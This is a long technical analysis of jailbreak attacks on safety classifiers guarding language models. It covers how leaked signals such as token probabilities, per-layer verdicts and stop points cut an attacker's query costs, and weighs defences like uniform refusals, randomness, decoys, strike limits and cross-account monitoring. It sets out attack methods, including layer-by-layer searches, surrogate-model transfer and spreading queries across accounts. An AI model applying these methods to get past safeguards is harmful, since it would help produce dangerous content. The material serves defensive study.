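The experiments don't depend on the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin ran jailbreak attacks on seven models released in 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. On the five OLMo and Llama models, they also ran attacks on hidden system prompts and on forgotten texts. Two of their attack methods were adaptive, meaning that each new query depended on earlier replies. A third reworded the request until something worked. They capped each attack at 2,000 queries.

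The comparison covered four levels of disclosure: the answer text alone, the text with token probabilities, the text with visible reasoning, and all three together. An adaptive attack needed about a thousand queries with the answer text alone, about a hundred when it also had token probabilities, and a few dozen with the full reasoning.

The saving from probabilities has a plausible explanation. One of the adaptive methods compares how likely the model is to comply with different versions of a request. When the service showed only text, the researchers had to estimate those likelihoods by sampling the model's output. Estimating a 10% chance with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 samples, whereas a service that shows probabilities provides the figure in one reply. A tenfold saving is therefore believable even without a theorem.

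To test the formula, Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the leakage at each level and plotted it against the number of queries, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 on such a plot means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. For the adaptive attacks, the fitted slopes ran from −0.97 to −1.03 across the seven models. They report that none differs significantly from −1, although their table lists a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, below the usual cutoff of 0.05. For the rewording method, the slopes ran from −0.32 to 0.26. Rewording does not use token probabilities, so showing them raised the estimated leakage without saving that attacker any queries.

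The slopes support an inverse relation between estimated leakage and cost for these two adaptive methods. They don't support the claimed minimum cost, because multiplying every cost by the same constant would raise or lower the line without changing its slope. The paper also reports that no adaptive attack went below the minimum, but that result covers only two methods, and a more efficient one could still do so.

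The leakage estimates are harder to interpret than the query counts. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small language model to predict, from what the service showed, whether an attack had succeeded. They took the highest of three estimates, each designed not to exceed the true value, and they acknowledge that the results are approximations. In the jailbreak tests, an attack succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the model's answer as harmful. Since success depended only on the answer text, probabilities and reasoning could, strictly speaking, add no information about it. Kaneko and Baldwin still estimate that showing them added about half a bit per query. The estimator may have found success easier to predict with the extra material. The attacker's real gain probably came from learning which change to try next, which $I(Z;T)$ doesn't measure.

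When the models' word choice was less random, the estimated leakage fell and the number of queries rose, while the slope stayed near −1. A developer could reduce this randomness to slow an attacker, but all users would get more repetitive answers.

The comparison is rough, but on these models and with these methods, token probabilities saved about nine queries in ten, and visible reasoning saved more. The figure of a thousand is less certain because the cap kept any recorded query count from exceeding 2,000. The success test was also lenient, because a moderation classifier can flag an answer that sounds harmful but is wrong or useless.

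### Dedicated classifiers

None of these experiments attacked a system with a separate hidden classifier. The moderation classifier only judged the answers afterwards and blocked nothing. This limits how far the figures apply to systems with a hidden classifier, because a safety classifier doesn't write an answer or an explanation. When an input classifier blocks a request, the main model never replies, so the attacker sees no token probabilities or reasoning. Those signals can help only when a request passes the input classifier and the main model refuses it, or when an output classifier cuts off a reply partway. MBZUAI notes that extra guardrails and differences in response time can also make a real system leak more or less than the measurements capture.

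A user who watches a reply appear can also see where an output classifier stops it. A reply of up to 500 tokens might stop after any one of them or run to the end, which makes 501 possible outcomes. The outcome could carry up to 9 bits, compared with one for a plain verdict. Most of those bits may be useless, but the stopping point shows roughly which part of the reply raised the score.

Seeing the classifier's score would help an attacker most directly. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) found that an attacker who knew the defence and used a classifier's score to guide the search got past a specially trained classifier on 47 of 50 harmful items (94%), with at most 300 calls per item. To find out how much the score contributed, researchers would have to run the same search on the same classifier with the score hidden.

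### When each layer gives its own verdict

Suppose a guarded system has three layers: an input classifier, the main model's refusal training and an output classifier. Suppose also that each layer independently lets through one candidate in 1,000. A random candidate then passes all three with probability $(1/1{,}000)^3$, or one in a billion. If the attacker sees only whether a candidate passes all three, the search takes about a billion tries on average.

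Now suppose the service reveals which layer blocked each attempt, and the attacker can build the jailbreak from three parts that each affect only one layer. The attacker tries about 1,000 versions of the first part until one passes the first layer, keeps it, and does the same for the second and third, for a total of about 3,000 tries.

Each layer's verdict shows the attacker whether the attempt got past that layer, much as a click on a combination lock reveals one correct number. It provides about 360,000 times as much information as a test of whether the whole attempt succeeded.

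The saving requires both visible verdicts and separable parts:

| What the attacker sees | Tries if each part affects only one layer | Tries if one random input must pass every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success only | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Overall success, and whether the first layer passed | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Every layer's verdict | 3,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

When the parts are separable, revealing only the first layer's verdict shortens the search about a thousandfold. When one random input has to pass every layer at once, the attacker learns only where each input failed from the extra verdicts. A real attacker would modify promising inputs instead of drawing new ones at random, so the length of the search would probably fall between the figures in the two columns.

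Real layers are rarely independent. Two classifiers trained on similar data, or built from related models, are likely to miss the same inputs. If a candidate that passes the first layer has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of the other two, the number of tries falls from a billion to 100,000, even though the attacker sees no additional signal. A classifier that reads the request along with the reply may also miss whatever got past the input classifier, so McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, gave their second classifier only the reply.

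Some layers don't multiply the attacker's difficulty. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system, an exchange that the probe lets pass never reaches the larger classifier, so an attacker who gets past the probe has got past both. Multiplying the two stages' miss rates would greatly overstate the system's strength.

Separability also fails, which usually helps the defender. Every part of a jailbreak sits in the same text, so a change that gets past one layer can trigger another or distract the main model from the question. McKenzie and colleagues' combined jailbreaks worked less well on the main model alone than the simpler attack they started from, and some combinations did much better than others even when each part had worked by itself. A block at the input also hides what the later layers would have done, so the attacker has to get past the layers in order.

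### What to stop showing

McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford built a layered system from public models and tested it with a set of clearly dangerous requests. When the attacker could tell which layer had blocked each attempt, they got harmful answers to 71% of the requests. An existing attack that treated the system as a single unit got harmful answers to none. The test favoured the defence, because the researchers had set the classifiers to reject 15% of harmless requests, more than most products could tolerate.

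The success rate was 33% when the attacker couldn't tell which layer had acted and instead prepared the jailbreaks on a surrogate system. The gap between 71% and 33% isn't a clean measure of what the layer verdicts were worth, because the surrogate attack had full access to its own stand-in classifiers and used about 15 hours of computing on a high-end chip, compared with 507 for the other attack. To save time, the researchers also chose the surrogate attack's best candidates by checking them on the target's individual layers, which a real attacker without layer verdicts couldn't do.

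Their advice to developers follows from the layer calculation:

- Make every refusal look the same, whichever layer caused it. The main model could write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision.
- Run every stage even after an early one has blocked the request, so that response time doesn't give away which layer acted.
- Restrict access to the classifiers. A company should avoid publishing them or close relatives of them, or offering them as a separate moderation service that anyone can query.
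- Make the classifiers different from anything an attacker could use as a surrogate, by training them on private data or starting from an unpublished model.

At the time of their study, Claude Opus 4's programming interface stated which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could work this out for GPT-5 by comparing replies to successive queries. Removing such signals has drawbacks. Running every stage on a request that the input classifier has already blocked uses compute on a reply nobody will see, and a uniform refusal makes it harder for an honest user to find out what went wrong. Anthropic tells Fable 5 users when a classifier has fired, giving up some of the protection that hiding signals provides in return for openness. Uniform refusals still conceal far less than the silent weakening at that model's launch, because the user knows the system has refused and doesn't know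 only which layer was responsible.

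## What concealment and randomness buy, and how secrecy wears out

If all refusals look the same, an attacker can't tell from them which layer blocked a request. A developer can also delay the classifier's decision, randomise it, replace the refusal with a weaker answer, or give a fake answer. Each of these measures also makes the service worse for honest users, because those whose harmless requests are flagged get the same treatment as attackers.

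### Identical refusals and late verdicts

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still gave reasons for blocks, so an attacker didn't have to guess which kind of safeguard had blocked a request. Anthropic's API returns the same stop reason for a refusal by the model and a block by a classifier, but a second field names the classifier, as Anthropic explains in its billing guide for Fable 5. OpenAI's API returns a specific error code when its cybersecurity safeguards block a request, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

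Withholding these reasons would make blocks harder for honest users to understand. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic also runs separate verification programmes for security work and life sciences, and a customer who saw only a refusal wouldn't know which to apply to.

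Delayed enforcement hides more than uniform refusals do. Suppose a service lets every request through to the model and cuts off an account once its number of flagged requests passes a hidden threshold. Over 1,000 requests, the attacker sees only whether and when the cutoff came. There are 1,001 possible outcomes, so the attacker learns at most 10 bits, compared with up to 1,000 bits if every request got a visible verdict.

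OpenAI does something similar for the models it rates as most capable in cybersecurity, and may suspend a customer's access if suspicious activity in their traffic passes certain thresholds. Requests below the threshold still reach the model, which may answer them, so this delayed enforcement suits harms that take many requests but does little against a harm that takes a single answer. For customers whose data it does not retain, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, presumably because it cannot review their traffic later. A whole organisation can lose access for up to seven days because of one user's activity, unless it labels each user with a separate identifier.

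Delaying a reply by seconds can also hide information from an attacker. When OpenAI suspects a user, it may hold back a reply until extra checks finish and then show all of it or none, according to its *Safety checks*. The attacker can then no longer see where a reply broke off, which could reveal up to 9 bits, but honest users wait longer. In an earlier version of its help pages, OpenAI added that a burst of risky requests could trigger checks on everything the account sent for a while, including unrelated requests. The outcome of a request may then depend partly on the account's history, so an attacker learns less about the input from it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of such a check does not mean the company has found a violation.

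### Flipping verdicts at random

Random errors look like a cheap way to spoil a search. Suppose the service reverses each verdict with probability $\eta$, independently every time. An attacker can send the same request $n$ times and go with the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the majority is wrong with probability at most

$$e^{-2n(1/2-\eta)^2}$$

For 99% confidence, this must be at most 0.01, so $n$ must be at least $\ln(100)/\big(2(1/2-\eta)^2\big)$. At $\eta = 0.2$ that is $4.605/0.18$, which rounds up to 26 repeats. At $\eta = 0.4$ it is $4.605/0.02$, which rounds up to 231 repeats.

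The inequality gives a safe number of repeats, and the attacker can manage with fewer. An exact calculation roughly halves the figures. The sequential test, which stops as soon as one verdict is far enough ahead, halves them again:

| Chance of a flip | Repeats by the inequality | Repeats by exact calculation | Average repeats with the sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 231 | about 130 | 59 |

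Noise of this kind multiplies the number of queries needed for each verdict by a constant. At $\eta = 0.2$, the search that found one candidate in a million with 20 halving questions would need 520 queries and would have at least an 82% chance of getting all 20 majorities right. Those 520 queries are still only about a thousandth of the half-million needed to test candidates one at a time.

The noise hurts honest users much more. The same flips would block 20% or 40% of harmless requests, and the higher rate is close to the 44% of conversations that Anthropic's first prototype refused. The flips would also let through 20% or 40% of the harmful requests that the classifier would otherwise catch. At $\eta = 0.2$, an attacker who resends the same blocked request, without searching for a better one, gets it through in five tries on average.

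A developer could avoid that leak by randomly turning passes into blocks but never the reverse. But then a single pass is enough for the attacker to know that a request can get through, so the attacker needs even fewer repeats. With a flip probability of $\eta = 0.2$, a passable request is blocked three times in a row only 0.8% of the time, and at $\eta = 0.4$ it is blocked six times in a row 0.4% of the time. The developer could instead fix the flip for each exact text, so that repeating a request reveals nothing new, but then an honest user whose request was unlucky could never get that wording through.

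Because of these drawbacks, a defender has to limit noise to requests near the decision boundary, where an attacker who sees only verdicts sends many queries and where, with luck, few honest requests fall. This band has to be narrow. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. Randomly blocking a fifth of those would refuse about 1.1% of all traffic, more than 20 times the 0.05% that the whole system flagged. Keeping the extra refusals to 0.05% at the same blocking rate would limit the band to 0.25% of traffic.

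Adding randomness may have fewer drawbacks within Fable 5's safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks. Letting a random share of these requests through would make the boundary harder to locate and give honest users more answers. However, it could also let through harmful requests disguised well enough to score inside the margin, which a firm block would always stop.

### Choosing between classifiers at random

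A service could also keep two classifiers and send each request to one of them at random. Two classifiers with similar training should agree on nearly all ordinary traffic and disagree mainly near their boundaries, so honest users should rarely notice the randomness. The false-positive rate is the average of the two classifiers' rates. The drawback for honest users is that the service may refuse a borderline request and answer the same one a minute later.

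Suppose a defender checks each request with one of two classifiers, chosen at random. Each classifier misses one candidate jailbreak in 1,000, and a tenth of the candidates that one misses also get past the other. One candidate in 10,000 then always passes, a tenth as many as with a single classifier, but 1.9 in 1,000 pass at least half the time, almost twice as many as with a single classifier. Random choice therefore hinders an attacker who needs a dependable jailbreak for a long series of questions, and may help one who needs a single answer and can resend the request. Running both classifiers on every request, and blocking it if either flags it, would stop the candidates that pass only half the time. It would also double the computing and could nearly double the false positives.

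The published evidence on random choice is thin. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, describe the verdict-only search that the UK AI Security Institute ran against deployed classifiers. Anthropic reproduced the attack, and an appendix lists three preliminary findings from its analysis:

- Randomly serving one of two similarly trained classifiers may improve robustness, even though each is vulnerable on its own.
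- Probes may resist this type of search better than classifiers that read text, possibly because inputs that fool a probe are harder to find.
- Training a classifier on attacks that worked may help it detect new ones of the same type.

Davies and colleagues give no figures for any of the three findings, and Anthropic was testing its own defences. The finding on random choice makes sense if the two classifiers miss partly different attacks. A plausible explanation for the finding on probes is that a probe reads the main model's internal values, so an input that distorts those values enough to fool it may also stop the model from giving a useful answer. For their search, Davies and colleagues assumed a classifier that always returns the same verdict on the same input and did not consider highly random ones, so their results don't show how far noise would have slowed the search.

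### Weaker answers, with and without notice

Several companies' 2026 models pass flagged requests to a weaker model. OpenAI sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the older GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of one client showed users a notice, although the request logs named the model that had replied, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Fable 5 always shows a notice when it falls back to another model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By September, Opus 5.5 was passing sensitive biology requests to Opus 5 and offensive security requests to Opus 4.8.

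If users are notified when a flagged request is switched to a weaker model, an attacker still learns the classifier's verdict and loses only the stronger model's answer. Honest users fare better than with a refusal, but the switch is still inconvenient because the conversation stays on the weaker model until they change it back, and the original request can then trigger the classifier again. Independent testers also have to decide whether to count the weaker model's answers toward the stronger model's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and that its rank on various tests depended heavily on how testers counted the fallback answers.

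Anthropic has also begun charging for some blocks on Opus 5 and 5.5, which it says is meant "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies when a biology, distillation or frontier-AI classifier stops a request before any output appears. (Distillation here means extracting a model's reasoning, for instance to train a competitor.) These classifiers have the lowest false-positive rates. Cybersecurity blocks remain free, even when they occur before any output. Charging raises $c$, the cost of a query, in the expected cost $c/p$, but doesn't hide anything from the attacker. Honest users also pay when one of these classifiers blocks them by mistake.

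If a safeguard gives no notice when it acts, the attacker has to judge from the quality of an answer whether it did. Fable 5's restriction on AI development first worked this way. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) relays Anthropic's explanation that attackers can test a visible safeguard for weak points, so the company needs longer to make one strong enough, whereas a hidden one can cover fewer requests and seldom flags a harmless one. Anthropic called its choice of a hidden safeguard the wrong tradeoff, and two days after launch it revised its *System Card* (2026) to describe a visible fallback instead. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

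In this account, a hidden safeguard's boundary can sit close to the requests it is meant to stop because attackers have trouble finding it, while a visible safeguard needs a safety margin. The episode also shows that a silent safeguard can damage trust even if it rarely acts. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that companies should guarantee how a running model behaves, and take this as seriously as the specifications they train it to follow, or the public will lose its reasonable confidence in what models do.

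### Answers meant to mislead

A developer can go further and make a failed jailbreak look successful. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) proposes harmless replies that look harmful, so that the attacker believes the jailbreak has worked and stops improving it. Automated searches are an obvious target because they rely on a program to grade each reply. In *HoneyTrap* (2026), several models together keep a suspected attacker busy. One writes vague, jargon-filled replies that make the attacker seem close to succeeding, and another monitors the replies and suggests how to make them more convincing.

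Ordinary noise makes the classifier's verdict less reliable, but decoys (fake answers meant to pass for real ones) also make it harder for the attacker to check whether an attempt worked. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 really succeeds, the service answers all the others with decoys, and the attacker's grader recognises 95% of decoys. Out of 1,000 attempts, the attacker collects one real success and about 50 decoys, so 98% of the apparent successes are fake. The attacker then has to check each one some other way. Checking a chemical procedure may take expertise or laboratory work, but an attacker can test a software exploit by running it.

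Software security has a longer history of wasting attackers' time. *Chaff Bugs* (2018) proposes adding unexploitable bugs to software so that attackers spend effort finding and studying them. It also describes tarpits, which answer suspicious network traffic slowly, and honeywords, which are fake password records stored beside a real one. Honeywords work well because an honest user has no reason to type one, so a login attempt with one almost certainly comes from a thief.

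Decoy answers have no such natural separation, since they go to whoever the classifier flags. At a false-positive rate of one exchange in 2,000, a service handling a million harmless exchanges would give convincing but false answers in 500 of them. Most of those would be about toxins, pathogens or security flaws, where acting on a false answer could be dangerous. A toxicologist who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere. Once people knew that a service used decoys, attackers and honest users alike would have to doubt even its genuine answers.

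### The case against relying on secrecy

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything but the key. Engineers still apply Kerckhoffs's principle because designs leak and are expensive to replace, while a key is short, random and easy to change. The strength of a key is also known. Guessing a 128-bit key takes about $1.7\times10^{38}$ tries on average, and with a sound cipher each wrong guess rules out only that one key.

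Nobody can calculate such a number for a hidden classifier. Its weights are secret, like a key, but it learned them from data, and its verdicts reveal something about them. An attacker also doesn't need to recover the weights, because one input that passes is enough. A good cipher gives no sign that a guess is close, but a classifier may, like the combination lock that clicks in the earlier comparison.

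Several defences introduced around 2017 made image classifiers seem safer than they were. They appeared to stop white-box attacks, many of which follow the gradient, which shows how small changes to an input would move the classifier's score. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker, but altered images could still fool the classifier. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Some of those defences used randomness, and the researchers cancelled its effect by averaging.

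The comparison with hidden safety classifiers is imperfect because Athalye and colleagues had white-box access and could average over as many samples as they liked on their own machines. Someone searching a commercial service has to pay for every sample and may be flagged each time. Still, the episode shows that a failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is strong, since the defence may only have hidden the signal the attack relied on.

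Surrogate models threaten secrecy more directly, because an attacker can search for jailbreaks privately on a surrogate and try only the best results on the real system. Open models make this easier. When OpenAI released safety classifiers with their weights, David Krueger, a professor at the Mila research institute, told Fortune (2025) that this "can help attackers as well as defenders". The release also lets outside researchers find and report weaknesses, which is harder with a closed classifier.

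A surrogate is useful only if inputs that get past it also get past the target. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) links this kind of transfer to similarity in how models represent text internally. A classifier is therefore more vulnerable to surrogate attacks if its developer built it from a public model, even if the finished weights are secret. McKenzie and colleagues' surrogate attack got harmful answers to 33% of requests from a system they had assembled from public models.

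Transfer attacks have a weaker record against classifiers that companies keep private. Davies and colleagues know of no attack developed on a surrogate model that produced a universal jailbreak of either system they tested (Anthropic's classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier). They add that attacks that use the target's own verdicts usually do better than those that rely on transfer alone. Keeping the weights and training data private has probably helped, though people who find such jailbreaks don't always publish them.

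If a classifier stays the same, secrecy can protect it less over time even without a leak, because attackers keep learning about it. Each verdict gives them a labelled example of what the classifier blocks, and they can pool their examples. Published rules, papers on training methods and new open classifiers also make it easier to build a model that closely imitates the hidden one.

### Secrets that are cheap to change

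Defenders can reply that a secret can be worth keeping even if it doesn't last. Suppose a search costs $2,000 and the resulting jailbreak is worth $100 a day to the people who share it. If the classifier stays in place for 60 days, they gain $6,000, three times what they spent. If the developer replaces it every two weeks, they gain at most $1,400 and lose money. What attackers learn expires sooner in the second case, even though the classifier is no harder to beat. This argument applies to crimes committed for profit. It is weaker where one day of access could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

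Kerckhoffs's principle allows secrets that can be replaced, as a key can, but classifiers are harder to change than keys. A developer can move a threshold in minutes, but a stricter one blocks more honest users and a looser one lets more harm through. A new classifier needs training and a fresh check for false positives, which rose when Anthropic retrained after the Amazon report. A developer could spread out this work by preparing several classifiers in advance and rotating them.

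A replacement classifier also has to block the jailbreaks that worked on the old one. Unlike a new cryptographic key, which has no useful relation to the last one, a classifier retrained on nearly the same data may keep many of its predecessor's weaknesses. A tentative result from Anthropic suggests that two similar classifiers don't share all their weaknesses. Before each change, a developer can measure the overlap by running known jailbreaks of the old classifier against the new one and counting the share that still work.

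## The cost to the attacker of being flagged

The calculations so far used the same price $c$ for every query. On a real service, a blocked query costs an attacker more than one that passes, because the developer can record it with the attacker's account, payment method and network address. After enough blocked queries, the developer may close the account or investigate its owner.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed counting flagged queries separately:

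$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of queries and $c_0$ is the small cost of sending each one. $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number that the classifier flags, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the added cost of each flag. Earlier researchers had tried only to reduce $Q_{\text{total}}$. When Debenedetti and colleagues reran five published verdict-only searches on an image classifier, the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries.

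A high share is hard to avoid, because an attacker learns most from queries that have about an even chance of drawing a flag.

The eggs in the title come from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. In a building with 100 floors, halving the range each time takes at most seven drops but may break seven eggs, while going up one floor at a time breaks at most one egg but may take 100 drops. Debenedetti and colleagues found that searches for images that evade a classifier can make a similar trade, using more queries overall to cut the number flagged by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3.

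The redesigned searches varied enormously in how many extra unflagged queries they needed to avoid flags. One sent fewer flagged and fewer unflagged queries. Another avoided about 340 flags but sent about 1.1 million extra unflagged queries, which helps the attacker only if a flag is more than about 3,300 times as bad as an ordinary query. The researchers guessed from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the true ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so it isn't clear whether this trade is worthwhile.

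They also tested a commercial detector of sexual images. The standard search needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while their redesigned search needed 311 queries, with 79 flagged. Facebook restricts an account for a day after seven violations. At seven flags per account, the standard search would use up 25 accounts and the redesigned one only 12, even though it sends more queries. These savings depend on changing an image in small steps, so they may not carry over to text.

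### How many accounts a search uses up

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in late 2025 AISI's automated search found universal jailbreaks for two deployed classifier systems, using only the classifiers' verdicts as feedback. The search took 660,000 queries and $330 for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and 800,000 queries and $210 for OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

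The dollar figures leave out most of what an outsider would have needed. AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and Davies and colleagues expect that ordinary accounts would have been banned after repeated flags. The search took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The search also targeted only the classifiers. To get past the main model's own refusals, the team used a separate jailbreak found by hand. AISI describes getting past the refusals as much the easier part.

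The jailbreaks also differed in how much information they extracted. AISI graded answers to unseen questions about biological misuse by checking for specific technical details. The average score rose from 0% to 25.5% against Anthropic's system, and to 68% with some further prompting. It was 75.6% against OpenAI's classifier. Both companies have since developed countermeasures to this particular search.

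An attacker without AISI's exemption would have needed a supply of accounts. If a search sends $Q$ queries, the classifier flags a share $f$ of them, and the company closes an account after $k$ flags, the search uses up about

$$\frac{f\,Q}{k}$$

accounts. If half of the 660,000 queries drew a flag and accounts closed after ten, that is 33,000 accounts, each lasting 20 queries. AISI says that its search triggered many flags but hasn't published the share, and the ten is an assumption too. The answer changes a great deal with both:

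| Share of queries flagged | Accounts closed after 3 flags | After 10 flags | After 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,200 | 660 | 66 |
| 10% | 22,000 | 6,600 | 660 |
| 50% | 110,000 | 33,000 | 3,300 |
| 80% | 176,000 | 52,800 | 5,280 |

In most of these cases the accounts would cost far more than the queries. AISI spent $330 on queries, and 33,000 accounts would cost the same amount at one cent each. At a dollar each, they would cost a hundred times as much.

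In the table, the company closes an account as soon as it reaches the limit. Suppose a search sends 800,000 queries evenly over 48 hours and half are flagged. If one account sent them all, it would collect its tenth flag in under five seconds. If the company took an hour to close each account, the account would collect more than 8,000 flags first, and the search would use up 48 accounts instead of 40,000. A strict limit on flags therefore achieves little unless the company enforces it quickly or limits how fast a new account can send requests.

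### Ten flags on an honest account

A rule that closes accounts after ten flags looks safe for honest users, at least on average. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's 2026 system, 1,000 exchanges bring 0.5 expected flags. If flags are independent, their number follows roughly a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events:

$$P(\text{10 or more})\approx\sum_{j=10}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-0.5}\,0.5^{\,j}}{j!}\approx 1.7\times10^{-10}$$

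That is about one account in six billion. Some 61% of users would see no flag at all.

Flags aren't independent, though, because they fall mostly on people whose work involves subjects such as toxins or software exploits. A virologist whose harmless exchanges are flagged 1% of the time can expect ten flags per 1,000 exchanges and has a 54% chance of reaching the limit. At a 2% flag rate, the chance is over 99%.

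A service might have a million honest users with 1,000 exchanges each, and one user in a thousand might be a specialist researcher whose exchanges are flagged 2% of the time. The average flag rate over all traffic could still be 0.05%, because the specialists account for only 0.002 percentage points of it. If every user's exchanges were flagged independently at that average rate, the ten-flag rule would almost certainly close no honest account. With the specialists flagged at 2%, it would close about 995, nearly all of them belonging to these researchers, for whom the tool may matter most.

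One person's flags also come in clusters. A security analyst may spend an afternoon on a single piece of malicious code, and if the classifier reads the whole conversation, the same file can trigger it at every turn, so ten flags may reflect one document. At the 12.2% refusal rate that Campbell found among student cyber-defence teams, a user would get a tenth refusal after about 82 requests. Newer restrictions probably raise such rates. In September 2026, the news outlet WDBO reported that Anthropic had added stronger safeguards against biological research that could also be used for weapons.

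A developer can reduce the damage by blocking at one threshold and counting strikes only above a higher one. Fable 5 needs something like this because of its wide safety margin. But the higher threshold also gives an attacker more room to search near the blocking boundary without collecting strikes.

Public figures on appeals don't show how often companies ban honest users. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024. A year later, the company banned 1.45 million accounts in six months, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. Anthropic's July 2026 edition reports 11.4 million bans for the first half of the year.

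Reversals came to 3% or 4% of appeals and just over 0.1% of bans. Neither figure shows how often bans are mistaken, since an honest user may never appeal and a reviewer may wrongly uphold a ban. Many bans also have nothing to do with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations as a ground for a ban, without giving a number. It also lists opening an account from an unsupported location.

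### Looking across queries and accounts

Strike counts treat each account separately and ignore what the flagged requests had in common. Cross-query monitoring, first developed for image classifiers, is meant to detect the search itself. A stateful detector stores recent queries and reacts when a new one is too similar to an old one, because a search sends many small variations of the same image. Chen, Carlini and Wagner argued in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) that this memory gives the defender a new advantage. A later system, Blacklight, rejected queries whose compact fingerprints matched too closely.

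*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng et al., 2023) later found that these two detectors and two others were highly vulnerable to attacks adapted to them.

Defenders have replied with stricter detectors. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that the same kind of adaptive attack beat its detector only by adding so much noise that the altered image was useless. This result is less reassuring for text, where a jailbreak doesn't have to resemble the original request. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives, for a broad class of these systems, upper bounds on the detection rate that better engineering can't remove, and shows how that rate trades off against false positives. Honest chatbot users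 rephrase and resend requests all the time, so a detector that reacts to any resemblance between requests would flag many of these users.

For language models, the monitor also has to connect requests from different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such a monitor for cyberattacks whose parts each look harmless. An ordinary monitor first gives every request a suspicion score. The system then represents the request's content as a list of numbers and uses it to group the request with similar ones from other users. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one operation.

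In simulated traffic, this monitor caught spread-out attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary one, with negligible delay for about 99% of requests. In a two-month test by people with full access to it, it also caught standard jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak on several accounts. A jailbreak search would probably leave the same kind of trace. However, the monitor's lead shrank as the number of harmless conversations per harmful one grew. The simulations had only 10 or 100, and a commercial service has far more.

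*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines how well such a monitor can work from the text alone. Khilar inserted campaigns spread over 50 accounts into real chat traffic. The campaigns were attempts to copy a model's abilities, not jailbreak searches. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost nothing. Monitors that pooled accounts caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But the 50 accounts made up at least 14% of those in view. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that worked with an acceptable false-alarm rate.

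Honest groups cause much of the difficulty in detecting a campaign. When several accounts ran the same standard mathematics test, as a company comparing models might, they set off the monitor about as often as a real campaign did. Khilar gives a bound for the worst case, in which an honest group behaves exactly like the campaign. If such a group appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and the company running the monitor tolerates false alarms in a share $\alpha$ of weeks, no monitor can catch the campaign in more than $\alpha/\pi$ of weeks. With such a group in one week out of ten and a 1% tolerance, the limit is 10%. For a jailbreak search, safety researchers who test classifiers from ordinary accounts would be such a group.

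A jailbreak search produces flags, which in one respect makes it easier to detect than Khilar's campaigns. A service with 100 million exchanges a day and a 0.05% flag rate records 50,000 flags daily. A search that adds 330,000 in two days more than quadruples the daily total, and the company can notice that without linking any two accounts. Spread over a year, the same search adds about 900 flags a day, or 1.8%, which could be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. But a year-long search has to cope with every change the developer makes to the classifier during that time.

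### Resellers, privacy and identity

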